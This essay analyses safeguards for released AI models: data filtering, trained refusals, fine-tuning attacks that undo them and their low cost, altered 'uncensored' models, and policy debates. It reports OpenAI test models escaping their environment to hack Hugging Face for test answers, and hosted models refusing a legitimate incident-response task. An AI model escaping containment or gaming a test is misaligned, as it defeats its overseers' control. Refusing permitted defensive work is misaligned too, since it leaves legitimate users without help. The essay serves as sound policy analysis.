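The strictest filter removed every document that the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that contained more scientific text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark TAR's developers had used. They found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which the model judged each answer separately. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no clear loss.

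The team then fine-tuned the models on documents about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't change what the filtered models knew about the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal calculations when it reads harmful text.

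O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This wasn't clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's style to help them guess.

### The price of putting it back

Ten thousand steps is a record for this kind of safeguard, but it isn't much work for a computer. The attacks took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take that time to cover all four of the team's fine-tuning runs. One run would then need

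17 × 2 / 4 = 8.5 chip-hours,

or about $43 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

Getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins. Collecting the dangerous material itself would take rarer expertise. However, once somebody has assembled a good collection, others could copy it and use it on every filtered model, so the difficulty of assembling it may protect the first model much better than later ones.

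Filtering still has the advantage that made TAR's restrictions on particular subjects promising. If somebody alters a copy of the model to write violent novels, that copy still lacks knowledge of virology. A person who wants help with a virus must find the missing material and train the model on it, or find somebody who has already done so.

### Supplying the material in the prompt

A user can also give a filtered model the missing information without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself. The provider of a hosted model could monitor these searches, but not those made by a downloaded copy.

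Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the summaries. But every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with summaries in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the papers can also read them, so the model may add little. That depends on how much work remains after the search. Finding one fact in a summary is easy, while comparing 50 papers and noticing a mistake in a laboratory procedure takes expertise. Human experts search their own subject better than novices. The same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large ones. Filtering could therefore still make a model worse at the harder work, but nobody has shown by how much.

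### Results from 2026

Filtering whole documents discards useful text. An article about genetically modified crops might contain one sentence about a hepatitis vaccine, and a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

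Rathi and Radford's largest word-filtered model learned very little medicine. Ordinary training could match its ability to predict medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and could match a document-filtered model's with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in neighbouring biology, and did no worse in other subjects. After the same refusal training, the word-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

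The figure of 7,000 describes how little the model learned. Restoring the knowledge would not take an attacker 7,000 times as much effort. In the fine-tuning test, the word-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the subjects, models and unlearning methods differed.

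Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as language models predict words. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. As in Rathi and Radford's study, filtering hurt larger models more on the missing proteins, and it left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The proteins came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for.

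A model may also learn some of what its developer left out. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that researchers could use Evo 2's internal values to predict the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus would be, without fine-tuning the model. It had apparently learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

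*DETER* (2026) suggests that suppressing knowledge during a model's original training may be more durable than leaving the material out. The study tested this with medical knowledge. In a model with about 1 billion weights, undoing the suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, and the gap grew with model size. If outside tests confirm the result, when a safeguard is applied may matter as much as whether the model has seen the material.

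The language models in these filtering studies have at most 6.9 billion weights, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 120 billion. Larger models seem to lose more from filtering, but they may also learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that users would remove its safeguards and measured what the altered model could do (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

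The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory procedures containing deliberate mistakes for it to find. To improve its hacking skills, they trained it on 264 puzzles from computer security competitions.

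They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

- In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser.
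- In computer security, the extra training made little difference, and o3 stayed ahead. No model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models.

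The test also let OpenAI check its own data filtering. The company had filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut those datasets. This shows that a developer can filter its data and get no measurable protection. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a subject from half the text about it. Casper and colleagues add that companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to explain why results differ.

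### Weak points in the test

Comparing new models with existing ones could make a series of risky releases look acceptable. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can say its own release changes little, while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

OpenAI's researchers may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They used limited training data and simple tools. They didn't try training the model further on the documents that had been filtered out, which is the obvious attack on a model with missing knowledge. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous tasks. OpenAI also ran most of the tests and made the release decision itself, although it consulted outside groups. But the researchers didn't fine-tune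 the rival open models, so the scores probably overstate how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers can already get.

Few other developers seem to have tried anything similar. In an August 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. Their examples of leading models date from 2025, so this is weaker evidence about later releases. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little about the attackers they expected.

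### Skills that a filter can't separate

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on specialized facts that appear in few documents. Programming knowledge is much harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because a security engineer looking for a flaw to repair needs nearly the same knowledge as a criminal looking for one to exploit. Removing text about attacks would also make the model worse at defence, and removing programming altogether would destroy much of the model's commercial value.

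When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on a good idea. Developers are trying to correct these weaknesses for every kind of work. A model that becomes better at long programming projects may therefore become better at hacking, even if it is not trained on any more text about hacking.

Filtering also does little to prevent simple behaviour such as writing insults. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but not to be abusive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes complex scientific knowledge from simpler tendencies. In some earlier experiments, removing abusive text even made models easier to trick, perhaps because they had become worse at recognizing abuse.

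Filtering mistakes matter because models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter for a dangerous subject has to find similar fragments in many languages. A stricter filter will miss fewer of them but also remove more harmless text.

### What honest researchers lose

*BioTIER* (2026) observes that only a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge concerns methods that could cause a catastrophe. It proposes keeping only the most dangerous topics out of training data, while leaving the much larger body of related research available. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* was far less precise, and many of the documents it removed were harmless.

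Leaving out dangerous knowledge can also remove abilities that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, might need. Maiwald and colleagues cite evidence that ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers left out many viral proteins, is substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

The provider of a hosted model can solve this problem by giving trusted users a database of the missing material. A developer that publishes weights could instead reserve a fuller model for vetted researchers. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a way to produce both versions from one training run, by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in certain weights and deleting those weights from the public copy. In its fine-tuning test, the reduced model took as long to recover the knowledge as a strictly filtered one. Researchers would still need the developer's permission to use the fuller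 model. A virologist without permission could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the public model, but would probably pay about as much as an attacker.

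## What the cases have in common and where released models differ

The five questions that explained the £8 lamp apply to films, games and models too. The table gives short answers for each case.

| Case | What it guards, and from whom | What the client must hold | What stays on a server | What one break gives everyone else | What survives the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | The shop's takings, from dishonest buyers | A price to display | Price list, payment and goods | A trick to repeat until the shop repairs its server | The rest of the business |
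| Film disc | The studio's sales, from its customers | The whole film and a way to unlock it | Nothing | A copying tool or an unlocked film | Sales to people who prefer the legal copy |
| PC game | Early sales, from people who would copy the game | The whole game | Activation and online matches | A cracked copy | Money earned before the crack |
| Anti-cheat software | Fair matches, from cheating players | The positions of visible opponents | The match, the accounts and the updates | A cheat that the next update may disable | Most matches |
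| Xbox One | Sales of games, from the console's owner | The games and the program that checks them | Online play, the shop and the updates | Instructions for delicate work on each console | Most of the console's commercial life |
| Filter beside a model | Third parties, from the user | The model, with or without the filter | Nothing | Very little, since anyone can switch off the filter | Protection for people who want it |
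| Trained refusals | Third parties, from the user | The ability and the refusals, in the same weights | Nothing | An altered copy | Refusals in unaltered copies |
| Tamper-resistant training | Third parties, from the user | The same, with refusals or gaps that take more work to undo | Nothing | An altered copy | Perhaps some protection against accidents |
| Data filtering | Third parties, from the user | General ability without the chosen facts | Nothing, unless the developer keeps a fuller model | A retrained copy, or the missing text | The gap in every copy that nobody has retrained on that subject |

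The shop and the online game can refuse service after someone breaks their safeguards, and defeating the protections on one Xbox One does little to help the owner of another. Film discs had neither advantage. Released models also lack both, except that data filtering makes people repeat some work for each missing subject.

These cases are not a random sample, because people write about protections that failed badly or held for a surprisingly long time, and rarely about those that nobody attacked. The table is therefore a better guide to which features matter than to how often protections fail.

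### The argument in five steps

The security engineers' case against safeguards in released models goes like this:

1. The user controls the machine.
2. The safeguard runs on that machine.
3. Whoever controls a machine can change what runs on it.
4. Other people can copy one person's success.
5. So the safeguard is advisory, and holds only while users leave it in place.

For a skilled user, the conclusion follows without any copying. Copying extends it to everybody else.

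The Xbox One shows that people can own a machine without controlling it. For 12 years its owners could run only what Microsoft allowed, even if they took the console apart. People who download a model usually run it on ordinary computers that they control. The largest models are a partial exception. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, point out that running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Anyone without the chips has to rent them, and the cloud company could close the customer's account if it noticed what they were doing.

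Whether a safeguard runs on the user's machine depends on its design. The careful shop checked prices on its server, and *Valorant*'s server decides which opponents to reveal. In a released model, filters and trained refusals run on the user's machine. Data filtering keeps certain facts out of the training data, so there is no running safeguard for a user to switch off. To undo it, they have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

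Users can change what runs on their own machines, but the time and money this takes can vary. A shopper can edit a web page in a minute, while StarForce copy protection kept one game from being cracked for more than a year. No defence in the TamperBench tests withstood every attack while leaving the model useful, but better methods may appear.

The cases differ most in copying. An altered web order benefits one buyer, and a *Valorant* cheat may stop working next week, but altered models spread as films do. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the use of altered models in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in total, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging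 Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as not suitable for all audiences.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 altered models, in which the busiest 5% of producers made 60% of the models. The models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a downloaded model may still refuse some, but the user can then try another copy.

The argument therefore works well for filters and trained refusals, and less well for missing knowledge. Even where it works, it shows only that the safeguard is advisory, meaning that users can choose to bypass it. An advisory safeguard can still be useful, as a seat belt is, but a seat belt mainly protects the person who chooses to wear it, while these safeguards mostly protect other people.

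### Why a released model is a harder case

The developer of a downloaded model has no server from which to watch for misuse, but can still gather some indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, monitoring altered versions that people publish, and building marks into a model so that investigators can trace its output or its descendants. They accept that such marks are harder to maintain once people have the weights, and that none of these methods lets the developer observe use directly again. The developer may learn of a new kind of misuse this way, but will rarely learn who is responsible.

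The developer can't ban anyone either. But many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can close their accounts. The police can also arrest a fraudster whatever software he used. But a prosecution comes after a crime and depends on finding the culprit, whereas a game ban takes effect before the next match.

The developer also cannot make anyone install an update. Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in a popular open-weight model may pass into many products built on it, and that a fix helps only if the makers of those products adopt it. Users, who also dislike compulsory updates, benefit from this freedom because a hosted model may change or disappear. A laboratory that has tested its work with one version of a released model can keep that version for ten years, though a criminal can also keep an old version.

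The most important difference is that the victims are usually third parties, and the harm to them can't be weighed against sales. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Harm to third parties also distorts the developer's incentives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a protection costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of losses. A publisher that would bear the whole loss will buy it. A model developer might bear only 2% of the same loss, through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. The protection would then save the developer only $400,000, so it won't buy it. Pollution involves the same kind of gap between private and public cost.

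Released models also benefit people outside the company. A hospital may adapt a free model to a neglected language and pay the developer nothing. A developer that considers only its own finances could therefore release too little or too much, and the analogy with piracy doesn't show which mistake is more common.

### Why it may be an easier case

A model developer can leave out most virology and still have a model that writes letters, translates and programs. None of the older industries could do this with their products. A studio, for example, can't sell a film without its ending. *Valorant* comes close by withholding the positions of opponents the player can't see. Model developers have less of this advantage when the dangerous skill is also the useful one, as with finding software flaws, or when a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt.

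Removing a safeguard might also damage the model. Some attacks in the TamperBench tests did this, but every model tested became harmful under an attack that did little damage.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) looked for subtler damage from the usual way of removing refusals. It compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with copies that one producer had altered, using economic decisions that never provoked a refusal. The unaltered models completed all 10,800 of their decisions, so any difference in the altered copies had to be a side effect. The altered copies did make different decisions. Gemma became less confident and Qwen more confident, and a worse ability to follow instructions didn't explain the changes. A company that uses an altered model to make decisions should therefore test it again, but these changes would be unlikely to deter a criminal from using one.

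Altering a model may even make it more useful for some work. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison by Li and colleagues in which models with trained refusals were less useful for analysing software flaws than altered models of the same lineage. The measurements so far don't support relying on damage to the model to deter people from altering it.

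The best reason for optimism is that most people never try to remove a model's safeguards. Altered copies made up under 2% of the models in the Hugging Face study, and a firm that builds a service on an unaltered model passes its default behaviour on to customers. Defaults may do more good in models than they did on film discs. A buyer who wanted to copy a disc met the protection at once, but someone who uses a model to summarize reports may never meet a refusal, and so may have no reason to remove the safeguards. The usual objection is that a few determined people do most of the serious harm, but this is more convincing for weapons than for harassment.

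### When the defender looks like the enemy

Koster warned that the client is in the hands of the enemy, but who the enemy is differs from case to case. For a film studio it was the paying customer, and for Microsoft it was the console's owner. For an AI developer it is supposed to be the few users who would hurt somebody. The developer can't identify those users, so the safeguard has to treat similar requests alike, which caused trouble for a company under attack in July 2026.

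Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, broke into part of the company's systems over a weekend and reached some internal data and passwords. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in. Its security team then wanted to use a language model to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

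The team began with leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords from going to another company.

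Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with refusals reduced and without the filters it uses for customers. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. So the attack needed neither an open-weight model nor a customer who had tricked a hosted one. A hosted safeguard is enforced on customers but only advisory for the provider, which can switch it off.

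Supporters of open weights drew strong conclusions from the episode. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as telling Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to President Trump, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called it a clear example of open models making defence easier, though he still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts.

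Delangue's business depends on open models, and his company's report is more careful. In it, the company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident shows that enforced safeguards can obstruct defenders, but one incident can't show how often they do, or how many attackers they stop. An advisory control would have delayed Hugging Face only until somebody removed it, but the company could not remove a control on another company's server.

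OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams more freedom. The programme solves the problem by identifying the customer instead of judging the request, and it works best for organizations that apply before they need it.

### What a model can't know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that this difficulty affects most attempts to prevent misuse within the model. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model, so a model can refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

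They make a similar point about propaganda. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarize real news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. They compare a model that no one can misuse to a computer that no one can use for bad things.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. For example, a model should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used. They say that safety depends mostly on how and where people use models, not that testing or training models is useless. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. Data filtering supports the reply, because if a model lacks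 the knowledge needed to grow a virus, the safeguard doesn't depend on who is asking.

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context* (title shortened) treats the problem of missing information mathematically. It examines how much help a hosted model must give an attacker if it is to give honest users useful answers. Suppose someone asks about a flaw in a company's software. Each possible answer has one value to an authorized tester and another to an intruder, both between 0 and 1. The four answers below follow an example in the paper, with invented numbers.

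| Answer | Value to the tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on repairs only | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Explanation of the flaw | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Complete working attack | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The provider may vary its answers. If it gives answer a with probability μ(a), and wants honest testers to get an average value of at least q, the least help it can give an intruder who receives the same mixture is

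Γ(q) = min Σ μ(a) u_M(a), subject to Σ μ(a) u_B(a) ≥ q,

where u_B is the value to the tester and u_M the value to the intruder. For q = 0.8, the best mixture is to explain the flaw half the time and supply the complete attack the other half. The tester gets (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.8 and the intruder (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55.

If an intruder can copy everything an honest tester would say and do, the provider can't give the two different mixtures. It can ask about their purpose, study the conversation or run a filter, but it will see the same evidence from both, however many questions it asks. The intruder's expected help can't be less than Γ(q), which is above zero whenever every useful answer has some criminal use. A provider therefore can't offer useful answers, a reliable limit on misuse below Γ(q), and access without credentials all at once.

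A credential, such as a verified job at a security company, gives the provider evidence that is harder to copy. Let β be the most help the provider is willing to give an intruder. Let d measure how differently the credential is distributed among honest and malicious users, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Let η measure how far intruders fall short of copying everything else. The provider can meet its limit only if

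β + d + η ≥ Γ(q).

In the example, if intruders copy perfectly (η = 0) and the provider wants β = 0.1, then d must be at least 0.45. If the two groups were equally common, a credential with d = 0.45 would let the provider tell them apart (1 + 0.45)/2 = 72.5% of the time. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee success, because criminals may steal a credential and approved users may turn out to be criminals.

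How well real attackers can imitate honest users has to be found by experiment. The paper cites a spying campaign in which the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security organization and split their task into innocent-looking parts. It also cites a test of 12 recent defences, in which attackers who had studied the defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Both suggest that η is often small for text alone, but neither measures it for a particular service.

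Hosting keeps its advantage despite this result, which excludes released weights because someone who holds them can change how the model chooses its answers. In the example, an intruder with a downloaded copy and no working refusals gets the complete attack every time, worth 0.9 instead of 0.55. Hosting reduces the help the intruder gets, and credentials can reduce it further. Data filtering removes answers from the list. If the model could not produce the complete attack, the intruder would get at most 0.2 from either the hosted or the downloaded version. But the honest tester would never get more than 0.6, and no credential could change that for the downloaded copy.

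### Opposite policies from the same argument

Someone can accept all five steps of the argument from precedent and still not know whether to publish a model. The decision also depends on how dangerous the model is without its advisory safeguards, what criminals could use instead, and how much good the release would do. People who agree that refusals are easy to remove therefore recommend quite different policies.

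One inference is that a developer should keep a dangerous model on its own server. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose levels of access, with open weights only when there is credible evidence that people can control the risks. They warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. They also note that, without a common standard, one company may publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous.

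Tse and colleagues, one of whose two organizations publishes open-weight models, similarly recommend that a developer judge the model as an attacker might alter it, then release it fully, release it in stages or suspend the release. They cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which approved security partners tested under controlled conditions before other users got access through a server. Z.ai released the weights last. The early stages give defenders time, but Z.ai cannot recall the model once the weights are released.

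Keeping a model on a server protects the public only while the weights stay there. Alec Muffett, a veteran security engineer, doubts that they will. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to a report that urged developers to guard their weights against theft. He thinks the report's advice would suit a company's personnel records but is useless for something as large and widely wanted as a leading model. He compares weights with the source code of Unix, AT&T's computer operating system. Universities got the code under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored, and copies circulated among enthusiasts for years. Around 1995 Linux, whose code anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out. He also cites attempts to control cryptography and to stop people copying music and films. He concludes that openness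 eventually wins, so companies should give their work away and try to stay ahead.

Muffett writes about keeping weights secret, not about safeguards inside weights a developer has already published. His examples therefore don't show that those safeguards work or that they don't matter. If he is right about secrecy, his examples weaken the case for hosting, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one.

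His comparison has limits even on its own subject. AT&T shared its source code with universities, while a model's developer can let millions of people use a model without giving any of them the weights. Linux also succeeded as a new system that people wrote themselves, which is closer to a rival training its own model than to someone stealing one. And his advice is about how to compete. A student reading the Unix source code was unlikely to get anyone killed, so AT&T's loss of control over it doesn't show whether losing control of a dangerous model would be acceptable.

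Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, which they consider far easier than building safety into a model. An analyst can look back over hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor had little evidence of how well companies monitored and reported misuse, because the companies published so little.

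Narayanan and Kapoor would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do. In 2024 they considered this risk low for finding software flaws and substantial for fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software flaws needs checking again. In July 2026 OpenAI's models discovered unknown flaws and combined them to enter another company's systems, and the update to the safety report puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading hosted ones. Defences outside the model also cost money, and mostly people other than the developers pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of that cost but see no legal way to make them do so.

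Gomes expects restrictions to drive people to unsupervised providers, but thinks fewer would leave if the restrictions came with an alternative, such as subsidized access to monitored cloud services. Such an alternative might keep most users where someone can check for misuse, though people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes the political argument in 2026. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic had not signed, and said it supported open models without dangerous abilities. Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he opposes spending political effort on an early ban. He estimates that the best hosted models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives some warning.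 He also expects governments to act quickly after the first serious harm, as they did after earlier disasters. Until then, he would let supporters of open weights try to prove him wrong, because the benefits could be large.

His policy relies on the first harm being small enough to serve as a warning. He thinks it will be for hacking, because criminals already hack people every day and the damage would grow visibly. He is less sure about biological weapons. Attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be none between the time models make an attack slightly easier and the time they make it far deadlier. A government that banned open weights after such an attack also could not recall the model the attacker had used.
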